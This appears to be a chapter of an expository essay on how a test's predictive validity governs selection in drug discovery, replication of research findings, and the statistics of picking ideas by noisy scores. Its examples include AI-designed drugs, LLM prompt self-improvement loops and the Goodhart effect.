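Companies usually apply several tests in sequence. In another of Scannell and Bosley's examples, the top tenth of candidates count as successes, and a candidate must score in the top tenth on every test to be selected. A perfect test would find one success for every 10 candidates screened. A single test that correlates with the outcome at ρ = 0.9 finds one for every 14. Two tests that correlate at 0.7 with the outcome and with each other find one for every 33, and three tests with correlations of 0.6 find one for every 70. About 71% of the candidates selected by the single test are successes, a higher rate than with the two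 or three weaker tests.

Adding tests of the same quality raises the success rate further but also rejects more good candidates. With four tests at ρ = 0.9, 91% of the selected candidates succeed, and the company has to screen 22 for each success. With four tests at ρ = 0.3, 48% succeed, and the company has to screen about 739.

An additional test can also lower the success rate when it correlates strongly with the first test but only weakly with the outcome. For example, a compound may do well on the first test because it would help patients or because of some peculiarity of the cells used. If the second test uses similar cells, the compounds that pass both are especially likely to have passed because of that peculiarity.

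Suppose the first test has a correlation of 0.5 with the outcome, the second has a correlation of 0.2, and the two tests have a correlation of 0.8 with each other. Among candidates with the same score on the first test, those with higher scores on the second are then worse on average, because 0.2 is less than 0.5 × 0.8. If the top tenth of scores pass each test and the top tenth of outcomes count as successes, requiring candidates to pass the second test as well lowers the success rate from 32% to about 27%. It also raises the number of candidates screened per success from 31 to about 67. The same could happen with two reviewers of research proposals who share a taste that has little to do with a proposal's value. Requiring both to approve a proposal would then make the selection worse, even though their agreement would look reassuring.

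Tests combine much better when they detect different reasons for failure, as tests of toxicity and efficacy do. But few candidates do well on both, so the company has to screen more of them.

### What a better test is worth

*Predictive validity in drug discovery*, which Scannell and Bosley published with six colleagues in 2022, extends the argument by applying the model to anything that ranks candidates, including the instincts of experienced scientists and the decisions of management committees. In their main example, where one candidate in 1,000 is good enough, raising ρ from 0.4 to 0.5 has about the same effect as screening 40 times as many candidates.

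They also estimate that, for a typical large company whose research earns a return of 11%, raising the ρ of everything it does before Phase I by 0.1 is worth tens or even hundreds of millions of dollars for each candidate entering Phase I. That is nearly as much as doubling the profit on every approved drug. Scannell's consultancy has clients that sell disease models to drug companies, which gives Scannell a commercial interest in this conclusion, but anyone can check the arithmetic.

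Estimating ρ for a real test is much harder, because companies try only the candidates that pass. Telling a correlation of 0.5 from one of 0.7 with confidence would take a sample in the hundreds. Scannell and colleagues suggest trying the test on drugs whose effects in people are already known, if enough such drugs exist. Otherwise, they recommend asking experts to estimate ρ and give a range, such as 0.7 with a 90% interval from 0.4 to 0.8. This is more informative than a rating of four out of five, which can mean different things to different people.

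If nobody can improve a poor test, it may be best to stop paying for it. Scannell and colleagues point out that regulators allow Phase I cancer trials with relatively little animal evidence of efficacy. Some companies still spend heavily on animal studies that predict little, perhaps because review boards and doctors expect to see the results.

### Limits of the model

Success in the model is all or nothing, so Humira counts the same as a drug with very few sales. A later section covers selection when value is continuous and skewed. The figures also apply only where successes are rare, at most about one in ten. Successes are that rare in early drug discovery but not in Phase III, where about half the drugs succeed.

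The results don't depend heavily on the assumption of normal distributions. A candidate succeeds if its usefulness is above the threshold, so only its rank matters. Replacing each candidate's usefulness with its exponential would make usefulness lognormal without changing any of the results. Scannell and Bosley repeated their analysis with other distributions in a supplementary file. They report that the results were sometimes identical, often similar, and sometimes different in predictable ways. The 2022 paper also reports that quality beat quantity under a wide range of conditions. The assumption would matter if scores occasionally contained enormous errors, because a very strict threshold would then mostly select candidates whose scores were inflated by those errors.

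Scannell and Bosley hypothesize that Eroom's Law arises because researchers stop using good tests once those tests have led to effective drugs. Tests of stomach acid secretion, for example, led to very effective ulcer drugs, which later became cheap generics, so companies had little reason to look for more. Poor tests, such as many of those using cancer cell lines, never led to drugs good enough to end the search, so researchers kept using them. The average test in use would therefore get worse over time even if no individual test did.

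In the model, such a decline could have had a large effect, but nobody has measured the average ρ over the decades. The trial record also suggests that it can't be the whole explanation. If the success rate fell from 20% to 9%, the extremes that Filipova and colleagues report, companies would need 2.2 times as many candidates in trials for each approval. But if costs doubled every nine years, they rose about 37-fold between 1963 and 2010, so most of the increase must have come from spending more on each candidate that entered trials. Poor tests may have contributed by prolonging the search for candidates, but more expensive trials and stricter regulation probably did too. Stricter standards also raise the threshold r, which lowers the success rate even if the tests stay the same.

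### Three searches for drugs

The history of antibiotics fits the model well. In the early 1930s, the German researcher Gerhard Domagk found Prontosil, the first useful antibiotic, after testing probably no more than several hundred dyes. He tested them on infected mice as well as on bacteria in culture. A culture test alone would have rejected one early dye that protected the mice, because the body has to convert it into its active form.

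By the late 1990s, companies were screening huge libraries of compounds against isolated bacterial proteins. GlaxoSmithKline ran 67 such screens with up to 500,000 compounds each, and found five leads but no broad-spectrum drug worth testing in patients. Scannell and colleagues think that many compounds that worked on an isolated protein could not get into a living bacterium, or were pumped straight back out. In their model, the best of 200 compounds on a test with ρ = 0.8 has about a 9% chance of success, compared with about 2% for the best of 10 million on a test with ρ = 0.2. These values of ρ are illustrative, and GlaxoSmithKline also had a harder goal, a drug that worked against a wider range of bacteria than Prontosil did. However, companies had found many broad-spectrum antibiotics between the 1940s and 1960s with tests much like Domagk's.

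A new test made it practical to search for hepatitis C drugs. Researchers isolated the virus in 1989 but could hardly grow it in the laboratory, so they had no practical way to screen drugs against it. A decade later, a group created replicons, shortened versions of the viral genome that copy themselves reliably inside cultured cells. Replicons lack the genes for the virus's outer structure, so they are less realistic than the whole virus. But they copy themselves with the same machinery, which the drugs had to block, and they gave consistent results. Companies used them to develop all of the first drugs that act directly on the virus, and these drugs can cure the disease.

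Stroke research is the opposite case. By 2007, at least 883 drugs had shown some benefit in animals with strokes, and researchers had tried 97 of them in patients. Only two clearly worked, aspirin and the clot-dissolving drug alteplase. Most animal studies measured how much of the brain was damaged, whereas the main human trials measured how well patients could function afterwards. The animal and human studies also often used different doses and treatment times.

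Rodent tests have a similar record for other acute injuries. *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality* (2026) reviewed 1,257 rodent studies of treatments for acute injuries, and 20% of them led to human trials. Of the 83 drug treatments with a known regulatory outcome, only three were new drugs approved for the condition the researchers had tested.

### Genetic evidence

Human genetics provides a more recent test of the argument. Some people are born with a gene variant that makes a protein more or less active, much as a drug would. If they are also unusually prone to a disease, or protected from it, the protein is a promising target. This evidence comes from people, so it should have a higher ρ than tests on cells or mice.

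Scannell and colleagues cite research in which drug projects with genetic support were about twice as likely to succeed as those without it. In the model, increasing ρ from 0.4 to 0.5 has a similar effect. Mendelian evidence, which comes from conditions caused by a single gene, predicted success much better than evidence from genome-wide association studies, which search the whole genome for variants that are more common in people with a disease. Mendelian evidence was more predictive when the inherited condition closely resembled the drug's target disease.

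These comparisons of past projects aren't experiments, so projects with genetic support may differ in other ways, such as by targeting diseases that are easier to treat. Still, we'd expect this pattern if ρ matters. The financial benefit is smaller than the doubling suggests, because companies can all see the same genetic evidence and crowd into the same targets.

Annual drug approvals have increased since genetic methods spread. According to *The Pharmaceutical Industry in 2025* (2026), the FDA approved an average of 25 new drugs a year between 2000 and 2010, about 50 a year between 2018 and 2024, and 46 in 2025. Scannell and Bosley attribute the start of this rise to better tests for certain cancers and rare diseases with simple genetic causes. But more approvals don't necessarily mean a lower cost per drug. Development is also slowing again. According to the IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D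 Trends 2026* (2026), trials took longer in 2025 and the gaps between them grew by three months.

### Drugs designed with AI

AI has made it much cheaper to generate and screen candidates. If Scannell and Bosley are right, it should improve success rates only where its predictions are good. Decodingbio's *A Conversation with Jack Scannell* summarises his argument that AI trained on data from poor biological models just produces wrong answers faster.

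*How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (2024) found that 80% to 90% of drugs from biotech companies founded around AI succeeded in Phase I, well above the industry's historical average. About 40% succeeded in Phase II, which is similar to the rate for other drugs. The sample was small, about two dozen molecules according to ProMarket.

More recent data show the same pattern with a better comparison group. Roland (2026), in *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, reports that over the latest three years, 75% of programmes at small drug companies that had verifiably used AI succeeded in Phase I, substantially more than at similar companies that had not. In Phase II the two groups did about equally well. This sample is also fairly small, and success rates across the industry have not changed.

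A likely reason is that most of these programmes used AI to design a molecule for a known target. Better design can make a drug safer and easier for the body to absorb, which helps in Phase I. Phase II depends much more on whether acting on the target helps patients, and a better molecule does little good if the target is wrong. Fewer programmes used AI to find the target itself, so there is little data on how well AI does that.

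An advantage in Phase I alone is still valuable. If we raise the Phase I rate in Norstella's figures from 47% to 75% and leave the other rates unchanged, the share of drugs reaching the market rises from 6.7% to 10.6%. Roland notes that the success rate in Phase II did not drop, though it should have if AI were merely pushing weak drugs through Phase I.

IntuitionLabs also lists prominent failures. DSP-1181, described as the first AI-designed drug to enter human trials, began testing in 2020, and its developers abandoned it two years later. BEN-2293 proved safe enough to test for efficacy but missed its goals in 2023. In 2025, Schrödinger stopped work on SGR-2921 after the treatment killed two patients. Too few AI-designed drugs have reached Phase III to measure their success rate there.

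## Replication: how many striking results hold up

Clinical trials eventually show whether an early result about a drug was right. Nobody repeats most other published experiments, so an exaggerated result can attract citations and inspire new proposals for years. Replication means testing a claim again with new data. Three large projects have done this for samples of published studies.

### Three replication projects

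*Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science* (Open Science Collaboration, 2015) repeated 100 studies from the 2008 issues of three leading psychology journals. Its 270 researchers used the original materials where they could and asked the original authors to review their plans. Of the original studies, 97 had reported a positive result. The replications counted as statistically significant if chance alone would produce so large an effect less than 5% of the time. If all 97 effects had been real and accurately measured, about 89 of the replications should have been significant, but only 35 were.

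Errington, Mathur and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating the replicability of preclinical cancer biology*, planned to repeat 193 experiments from 53 high-impact papers published from 2010 to 2012. Missing details, data and materials slowed them so much that they completed only 50 experiments, from 23 papers.

The newest project is part of SCORE, a programme that the US defence research agency DARPA funded to study the credibility of social science. In *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues (2026) drew papers at random from well-known journals in fields such as economics, education and psychology, and completed replications of 164 papers from 54 journals.

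| Field | Positive results tested | Significant again, in the same direction | Effect size, original → replication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychology | 97 studies | 36% | mean correlation 0.40 → 0.20 |
| Cancer biology | 97 effects | 43% | median standardised difference 2.96 → 0.43 |
| Social and behavioural sciences | 164 papers | 49% | median correlation 0.25 → 0.10 |

When studies were repeated, effects shrank by about half in psychology, 85% in cancer biology and 58% in SCORE. Some shrinkage was inevitable because the projects mostly selected positive results, which are more likely to have been inflated by chance.

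The share of results that replicate depends heavily on how replication is defined, as *The Quantification of Replicability* (2026) stresses. Tyner and colleagues applied 13 criteria to their data and got replication rates from 29% to 75%. A failed replication also doesn't prove the original result wrong, since the new study may differ in some way that matters.

A completed experiment that has passed peer review is only a moderately good guide to the size of an effect. The rank correlation between published effect sizes and those in the replications was 0.51 in psychology, 0.47 in cancer biology and 0.43 in SCORE, though errors in the replications lower these figures somewhat. The strength of the original evidence also helps predict whether a result will replicate. One measure of it is the p-value, the probability that chance alone would produce a result at least as extreme. In psychology,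 63% of results with a p-value below 0.001 replicated, compared with 18% of those above 0.04.

Some of the error comes from the analysis rather than the data. The Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) summarises a SCORE study in which at least five analysts independently reanalysed the data behind each of 100 papers. 34% of the reanalyses came within a narrow margin of the original effect, although 74% reached the same conclusion. Another SCORE team tried to repeat the original analyses in 143 papers and got exactly the same result for 54%.

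### Machine learning

Recent large efforts in machine learning have mostly measured whether AI agents can rerun or rebuild published work. In *Reproducing ICML 2026*, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, asked coding agents to reproduce the major claims of every paper at ICML, a leading conference. In 19 days, 1,221 participants and their agents examined 2,226 papers, according to Abid's summary, *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML*. They verified at least one claim in 51% of the papers and fully reproduced 12%. In 23%, at least one claim was false or in dispute. Separate teams got conflicting results for 242 papers, so a single failed attempt by an agent is weak evidence against a paper.

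*RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four agents could reproduce the central results of 100 papers from NeurIPS 2025, another leading conference. Where the code, data and trained model were available, the best agent reproduced 41% of the papers. Where the agents had to write the code themselves, a different agent did best, with 15%. Failed attempts used only 29% of their computing budget on average, which suggests the agents often stopped too early, so these rates are a poor estimate of how many of the papers are wrong. In an earlier effort cited in *RECLAIM*, people reproduced 162 of 255 papers without using the authors' code.

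Missing materials cause similar trouble in finance. In *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research* (2026), agents reproduced 42% of 305 published claims, but 83% of the few claims for which they could find the authors' materials.

Research on optimizers shows more clearly how far effects shrink. An optimizer is the algorithm that adjusts a model's parameters during training, and AdamW has long been the standard choice for language models. Many papers claim that a new optimizer trains models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) compared AdamW with ten alternatives after carefully tuning the settings of all eleven. No alternative was more than 1.4 times as fast as AdamW, and the best were only about 1.1 times as fast on the largest models tested, which had 1.2 billion parameters.

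Much of the original advantage came from comparing a new method with a badly tuned AdamW. In one widely copied setup, changing AdamW's learning rate, which controls the size of each update, doubled its speed. *On Empirical Comparisons of Optimizers for Deep Learning* (2019) had already reversed or erased published rankings just by tuning more settings. Repeating the same unfair comparison would have reproduced the exaggerated speed-up, so a result can replicate and still be misleading.

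### The rounded buttons

In 2023, Dipayan Biswas, Annika Abell and Roger Chacko reported that rounding the corners of buttons on a website increased clicks by 55%. Their best evidence was an A/B test, which shows visitors one of two versions of a page at random. The square version got 32 clicks from 445 visits and the rounded version got 53 from 474. The p-value was 0.037, just below the usual threshold of 0.05.

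Kohavi, Linowski and colleagues, who had reviewed thousands of such tests, found the result implausible (*Power Analysis is Essential*, 2026). Changes to web pages rarely increase clicks by more than 2% or 3%, and at Airbnb the average successful experiment on search improved conversion by 0.3%. Before they had results of their own, they asked other practitioners to predict the effect of rounded corners. Among the 87 who had worked on more than ten A/B tests, the median prediction was 0.1% and the highest was 8.2%.

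They then measured the effect on the websites of SeaWorld Orlando and two Norwegian retail chains, with over 7.1 million users in total. Rounded buttons got 0.16%, 0.29% and 0.73% more clicks, none of them a statistically significant difference. The combined estimate was 0.21%. From their figures, I calculate a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.02% to 0.44%, which rules out a large effect on these sites but not a tiny one.

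The original test was far too small. With so few visits, chance alone produces differences with a standard deviation of about 24% of the baseline click rate, so only a difference of about 46% or more would have been significant. If the true effect is 0.21%, Kohavi and colleagues calculate that a significant positive result would exaggerate it by a factor of more than 200 on average. Reliably detecting a 2% effect would have required over 516,000 users for each version.

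Significant results are also less reliable because few such ideas work. At several organisations that run many A/B tests, the median success rate is about 10%. At that rate, 22% of significant improvements would be false positives even if every test had an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. The original button test had only a 3% chance of detecting a 2% effect, and if every test had that chance, 88% of significant improvements would be false positives.

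Kohavi and colleagues had to test different buttons on different websites, because the original website no longer exists. These differences would have to change the effect more than a hundredfold to reconcile their results with the original, and another company's tests on two other websites also found effects below 1%.

### How errors imitate a heavy tail

People notice large results, and the largest tend to contain the most luck and error. A collection of measured effects can therefore look heavy-tailed even when the true effects are all the same.

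Suppose 1,000 ideas each increase clicks by exactly 0.2%. Companies test 900 of them on millions of users, with a typical error of 0.12 percentage points, as at SeaWorld, and the other 100 on about 900 visits each, with a typical error of 24 points. If we count negative results as zero, the 1% of ideas with the largest measured gains account for more than a third of the total measured gain, though their true share is 1%. That is almost as much as under a lognormal with σ = 2. The heavy tail comes entirely from mixing precise tests with imprecise ones. If every test had the same normally distributed error, the measured effects would be normally distributed too.

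Errors in real research can also be very uneven. When a language model reanalysed published studies in *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences using large language models* (2026), most of its estimates were fairly close to the original effects, but a few were very far away.

This problem hardly affects citation counts or drug sales, which are counted directly, though they do reflect luck. It affects surveys of patent value more, because inventors estimate the values from memory. Suppose their errors are independent of the true value and have a standard deviation of 1 on the log scale, so that a typical estimate is wrong by a factor of 2.7. Correcting for these errors lowers σ for European patents from 2.15 to 1.90 and the top 1%'s share of total value from 43% to 34%, which is still a heavy tail.

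The replication projects also provide some evidence that error did not create most of the inequality between published effects. If it had, effects should have been more equal, relative to their average, in the replications than in the original studies. In psychology they were less equal, with a standard deviation of about half the mean in the original studies and 1.3 times the mean in the replications. Judging by the median sample size, sampling error explains only about a fifth of the variance in the replications. In cancer biology, the ratio of the mean effect to the median rose from 2.1 to 3.2, though these experiments were small and their estimates noisy.

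In the replications, many effects fell close to zero while a minority stayed large. A likely reason for the drop is that journals mostly publish significant results, which keeps small effects out of the record. This selection makes the largest effects look larger than they are and hides how many ideas achieve almost nothing.

### True findings and valuable findings

An effect can shrink by 90% and still be valuable. An optimizer that is 1.1 times as fast as AdamW saves about 9% of the computing needed for pretraining, the most expensive stage of building a language model. Kimi K2, a large Chinese model, was trained with a variant of one of the optimizers that Wen and colleagues tested. A 0.21% increase in clicks may be just as real, but most companies could not detect it, and they probably have better ideas to try.

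False findings can have a large measured impact. A 2010 experiment with 42 students reported that holding a "power pose" for a minute changed people's hormones and made them feel more powerful. A larger replication failed in 2015, and the lead author renounced the claim a year later, but Kohavi and colleagues report that a talk promoting it has over 74 million plays. A filter trained to predict attention would have rated that study highly. Following up false findings can also be expensive. Errington and colleagues describe a research institute that retested more than 100 potential drugs for ALS, a fatal nerve disease, in a mouse model in which earlier studies had found benefits. None worked in the retests, and eight had failed in clinical trials that cost millions and involved thousands of patients.

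Replication rates may not apply to the few findings that matter most. The psychology project and SCORE sampled broadly and left out many studies that were too expensive or difficult to repeat. A random sample of 164 papers would contain only one or two from the most valuable 1%. But well-known results don't seem to be more reliable. The cancer project chose high-impact papers, and the drug companies Bayer and Amgen reported replicating only 25% and 11% of the promising studies they tested, though they published few details. In psychology, the importance of a result had little relation to whether it replicated, and surprising results replicated less often.

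Low replication rates need not eliminate the most valuable findings. Suppose half of all findings are false and worthless, and a finding's value if true is unrelated to whether it is true. With σ = 2, the total value halves, but the top 1%'s share rises from 37% to 48%. Suppose instead that ten findings would each be extremely valuable if true, and that each independently has an 11% chance of being true, which was the replication rate at Amgen. The chance that at least one is true is then 69%.

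Filtering proposals by how likely their results are to replicate would therefore tend to discard surprising ideas, some of which would be worth far more than the safe ones. The Open Science Collaboration argues that a healthy field will have many false starts, because there would be little reason to do research if initial ideas were always correct. A laboratory loses less time to false starts if it repeats a striking result, with a larger sample or a better-tuned baseline, before committing years of work to it.

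## The mathematics of selecting ideas by a noisy score

Scannell and Bosley's model of drug discovery treats every candidate as either a success or a failure. For research ideas, the size of a success also matters, because one proposal can be worth hundreds of others. The gain from a filter then depends on its predictive validity ρ, the number of proposals it chooses among, and the distributions of the true values and the scoring errors.

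### Normal values and normal errors

The arithmetic is simplest when values and scores both follow a normal distribution and each is measured in standard deviations above its own mean. As in the drug model, proposals with a score of s then have an average value of ρs. Best-of-N selection keeps the highest-scoring of N candidates, so the expected value of its winner is ρ times the expected highest score among the N. A perfect score has ρ = 1, so selecting with an imperfect one achieves exactly the fraction ρ of the possible gain over a random choice.

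*Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* (Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues, 2024) shows that the expected value of the largest of N draws from a standard normal distribution is about (0.2069 ln ln N + 0.942)⁴. Because ln ln N grows extremely slowly, so does the gain from having more proposals. The table gives this expected value in standard deviations above the mean.

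| Number of proposals | Perfect score | ρ = 0.6 | ρ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.93 | 0.46 |
| 100 | 2.50 | 1.50 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.95 | 0.97 |
| 10,000 | 3.86 | 2.31 | 1.16 |

Going from 100 proposals to 10,000 raises the expected value of the winner by 54%, whatever ρ is, while doubling ρ doubles it. A laboratory whose score has ρ = 0.3 would need about two million proposals to do as well as one that chooses among 100 with ρ = 0.6.

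### The winner's curse

The idea with the highest score tends to be worth less than its score, even if the scores are right on average, because choosing the highest score favours overestimated ideas as well as valuable ones. Smith and Winkler (2006) illustrate this in *The Optimizer's Curse* with three options that are all worth zero. If the estimates have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate averages 0.85. With 30 options, it averages about 2, according to *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*.

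The optimizer's curse is weaker when the options' true values are further apart. *Correction to: The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) gives figures for three options with evenly spaced true values. If neighbouring options differ by one standard deviation of the error, the expected disappointment is 0.54 and the best-looking option is truly the best 73% of the time. If they differ by two standard deviations, the expected disappointment falls to 0.21 and that share rises to 92%. The original paper gave the 0.54 figure as 0.22 because of a mistake in the simulation.

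With many candidates, ρ determines how much the winner's estimate overstates its advantage over the average proposal. Suppose true values are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and each estimate is the true value plus an independent normal error. The estimates then have a standard deviation of 1/ρ. If M is the expected maximum of N standard normal draws, the winner's estimate is on average M/ρ above the mean, but its true value is only ρM above the mean. The estimate therefore overstates the winner's advantage by a factor of 1/ρ², which is 2.8 at ρ = 0.6 and 11 at ρ = 0.3.

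Smith and Winkler recommend treating each estimate as uncertain evidence and combining it with a prior, the distribution of values we would expect before seeing any estimates. In the example above, this multiplies each proposal's apparent advantage by ρ². The correction makes the forecasts more accurate, but it can change the ranking only when some estimates are noisier than others. A reader's comment on *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It* describes ten boxes of gold coins, each labelled with an estimate of its contents. One label is exact and shows 50. The other nine can be wrong by up to 19 coins in either direction, and the highest of them shows 60. Those nine boxes all contain 45 coins, so choosing the highest label yields five fewer coins than choosing the exact one. A laboratory faces the same problem if five experts have carefully reviewed some proposals and the rest have only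 a quick score from a model.

Overestimating the chosen proposal and choosing the wrong one are different mistakes. Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, call the loss from choosing the wrong one regret. Suppose the best proposal is worth 10, but a laboratory picks one worth 8 that it estimated at 13. It has overestimated its choice by 5, and its regret is 2. In their simulations of experiments that compare several treatments, choosing the treatment with the best raw average kept regret low. Correcting for overestimation mattered for predicting how well the chosen treatment would do. A laboratory that has already decided to run 20 experiments can therefore rank proposals by uncorrected scores if the scores are equally reliable, but it needs corrected scores to decide whether the experiments are worth running.

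### The curse in self-improving AI systems

Some AI systems improve themselves by proposing changes and keeping those that score better on a small set of test questions. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, studied this process in Qwen language models that rewrote their own instructions for tasks such as classifying questions and sorting bank customers' messages. In each round, the model wrote four new versions of its instruction, and the system kept the best one if it beat the current version on the same test questions used in every other round. Hu and Tang measured the real improvement on 600 other questions.

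On fresh test questions, their formula for the average overstatement is (1 − h²) × σ × M, where σ is the standard deviation of the candidates' measured gains, h² is the share of that variance that reflects real differences, and M is the expected maximum, which is 1.03 for four candidates. If measured gains have a standard deviation of 10 points and a quarter of the variance reflects real differences, the top-scoring candidate's measured gain is about 7.7 points too large on average.

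By the end of the runs, systems that used 16 test questions scored 13 to 20 points higher on those questions than on the 600 others. With 256 test questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points. Hu and Tang also tested GEPA, a published method for improving instructions. With 16 questions, its measured gains were 38.8 points on question classification and 18.8 on bank messages, but the real gains were 19.2 and 1.2.

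A larger test set didn't always lead to better choices. After a longer run on question classification, GEPA's real gain was nearly the same with 16 questions (18.5 points) as with 256 (19.0), probably because the smaller test let it try about ten times as many versions. In the simpler loops, the larger set raised the real gain on the same task from 13.7 to 24.2 points for the smallest model, but it made no clear difference in mathematics.

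Most of the proposed changes were bad, and after the first rewrite only 4% to 39% of new versions improved on the current one. This makes the curse worse, because a harmful change passes only if a positive measurement error outweighs the harm. If the system accepts a change that lowers performance by one standard deviation of the measurement error, the measured gain is too high by 1.53 standard deviations on average, so the change looks like an improvement of about half a standard deviation.

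A filter should demand a larger measured gain when most proposals are bad and measurement error is large compared with the differences between their effects. If the average proposed change has an effect of μ, effects have a standard deviation of s, and measurement errors are independent with a standard deviation of e, Hu and Tang show that the best threshold for a single decision is −μe²/s². For example, if the average change lowers performance by 5 points, s is 5 and e is 10, the system should accept a change only if it measures at least 20 points better. If e is 5, the threshold falls to 5 points.

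None of the stricter rules that Hu and Tang tried did better over whole runs than keeping whichever version scored higher. A conventional significance test on 16 questions lost 7.4 or 12.3 points of real improvement on question classification, depending on the model. This was probably because the first rewrite was often a large improvement that so small a test could seldom confirm. Hu and Tang also scored the first and latest versions on 64 questions that the system had never used for selection, which removed the average bias in the reported gain and reduced its typical error from 15.5 points to 5.7.

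### When value is lognormal

The value of research ideas is closer to a lognormal distribution than to a normal one. Let ρ now be the correlation between the score and the logarithm of value. The filter keeps the share p of proposals whose standardised scores are above a cut-off z. The cut-off is 1.28 when p is 10% and 2.33 when p is 1%.

To find how much of the total value passes, give each proposal a weight equal to its value. If the logarithm of value is normal with a standard deviation of σ, this weighting moves its whole distribution up by σ standard deviations without changing its shape. The scores move up by ρσ, because their correlation with log value is ρ. The share of the total value above the cut-off is therefore the chance that a normal variable with a mean of ρσ and a standard deviation of 1 exceeds z:

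share of value kept = Φ(ρσ − z)

Dividing this by p gives the average value of the selected proposals relative to that of the whole pool. With ρ = 1, the formula reduces to the first section's result for the top 1%'s share of a lognormal.

The table uses σ = 1.5, the estimate for patents if ideas account for half of the variance in log impact. Each cell gives the share of total value kept, followed by the average value of the selected proposals as a multiple of the pool's average.

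| ρ | Keep 10% | Keep 1% | Keep 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 20% (2.0×) | 3.0% (3.0×) | 0.4% (4.1×) |
| 0.6 | 35% (3.5×) | 7.7% (7.7×) | 1.4% (14×) |
| 0.75 | 44% (4.4×) | 11% (11×) | 2.5% (25×) |
| 1 | 59% (5.9×) | 20% (20×) | 5.6% (56×) |

Suppose a laboratory can test 100 proposals and has a score with ρ = 0.3. If it picks the 100 highest-scoring proposals from a pool of 1,000, they are worth 2.0 times the average. Expanding the pool to 10,000 raises this to 3.0 times. Keeping the pool at 1,000 and doubling ρ to 0.6 raises it to 3.5 times, so doubling the score's validity helps more than generating ten times as many proposals.

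A more accurate score also makes stricter filtering more worthwhile. Selecting the top 1% of ideas instead of the top 10% raises the average value of the selected ideas by 50% at ρ = 0.3, but more than doubles it at ρ = 0.6.

If the pool is fixed and the laboratory is deciding how many proposals to test, a strict filter discards much of the value. At ρ = 0.3, lowering the selection rate from 10% to 1% cuts the number of tests by 90% but loses 85% of the value that would have passed. In a pool of 1,000, the 10% filter passes an average of about three of the ten best proposals, and the 1% filter passes about 0.5. At ρ = 0.6, the averages are six or seven and about two.

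The best cut-off depends on the cost of a test. A proposal with a standardised score of s has an expected value of exp(ρσs − ρ²σ²/2) times the average, and it is worth testing if this exceeds the cost. If a test costs three times the value of the average proposal, only the top 0.4% of proposals are worth testing at ρ = 0.3, compared with the top 5% at ρ = 0.6. When testing is this expensive, a more accurate score justifies testing more proposals, because it identifies more whose expected value exceeds the cost.

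The formula depends on ρ and σ only through their product. If σ is about 0.75, close to the estimate from citations, a score with ρ = 0.6 gives only the gains the table shows for ρ = 0.3. If the score can't distinguish worthless proposals from the others, the filter removes the same share of both, so the worthless ones don't change the result. A score that recognises them does better than the table suggests.

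The winner's curse is far more severe on this scale. With σ = 1.5 and ρ = 0.6, an unbiased estimate of log value has an error with a standard deviation of 2, so it is typically wrong by a factor of about seven. The highest of 100 such estimates is typically too high by a factor of about 55. A forecast that a laboratory's top proposal is worth a thousand times the average is therefore likely to be far too high, though that proposal may still be the best one to run.

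### From pairwise accuracy to correlation

Many studies of research judgement report how often a judge picks the better of two proposals. To use the table, we need to convert this pairwise accuracy into ρ.

Take two proposals at random and subtract one's score and log value from the other's. If scores and log values are jointly normal, so are these two differences, and their correlation is also ρ. The judge is right when the differences have the same sign, which happens with a probability of c = 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π. Dunlap (1994), in *Generalizing the Common Language Effect Size Indicator to Bivariate Normal Correlations*, introduced this measure. Solving for ρ gives

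ρ = sin(π(c − 1/2))

A 60% accuracy corresponds to ρ = 0.31, 70% to 0.59 and 77% to 0.75. *CL: The Common Language Effect Size Statistic* (Wuensch, 2015) gives the example of fathers' and sons' heights, which have a correlation of 0.40. If Joe is taller than Sam, there is a 63% chance that Joe's son is taller than Sam's. The conversion also works for lognormal values, because taking logarithms does not change which proposal is better.

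Small differences in accuracy matter more than they appear to. Near 50%, each additional percentage point of accuracy adds about 0.03 to ρ. In the table, when 10% of proposals are selected, those chosen by a judge with 77% accuracy are worth 4.4 times the average, compared with about 2.0 times for a judge with 60% accuracy. When 1% are selected, the figures are 11 times and about 3 times.

The conversion assumes that the pairs are random, but researchers often leave out pairs that are too close to call, which makes the judge look better. For example, if a judge has a true ρ of 0.3 and a benchmark includes only pairs whose log values differ by more than one standard deviation of such differences (about a third of all pairs), the judge would get about 68% of them right. The formula would convert this to a ρ of 0.54. Errors in the recorded outcomes, on the other hand, make a good judge look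 worse.

Pairwise accuracy is also measured across the whole pool, while a hard filter depends almost entirely on the top of the ranking, so a judge can be right about most pairs and still put the wrong proposals first.

### Goodhart's law and heavy-tailed errors

When the distributions are normal, a stricter cutoff always selects better proposals on average, although they fall further short of their scores as the cutoff rises. Goodhart's law, the idea that people can no longer rely on a measure once they start aiming for high values of it, is therefore too pessimistic in this case. With other distributions, whether a stricter cutoff still selects better proposals depends largely on the tail of the error.

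Suppose a proposal's score is its true value plus an independent error, and the score is extremely high. If value and error are both normally distributed, the proposal probably has a fairly high value and a fairly large error, because a very large error is so unlikely. If only the error is heavy-tailed, an error of 100 may be nearly as likely as one of 95, so a score of 100 most likely belongs to an ordinary proposal with an enormous error.

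Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, formalize this as two theorems about proposals that score above a threshold t. The first assumes that the error has a property slightly stronger than a heavy tail: when the sum of two independent errors is very large, it is almost always because one of them is. It also assumes that value has a sufficiently lighter tail, so that P(value > t) / P(error > t) goes to zero even after we multiply it by t to some power greater than 1. As t rises, the average value of the selected proposals then approaches the average of the whole pool, so extreme selection is no better than choosing at random, though a little selection may help.

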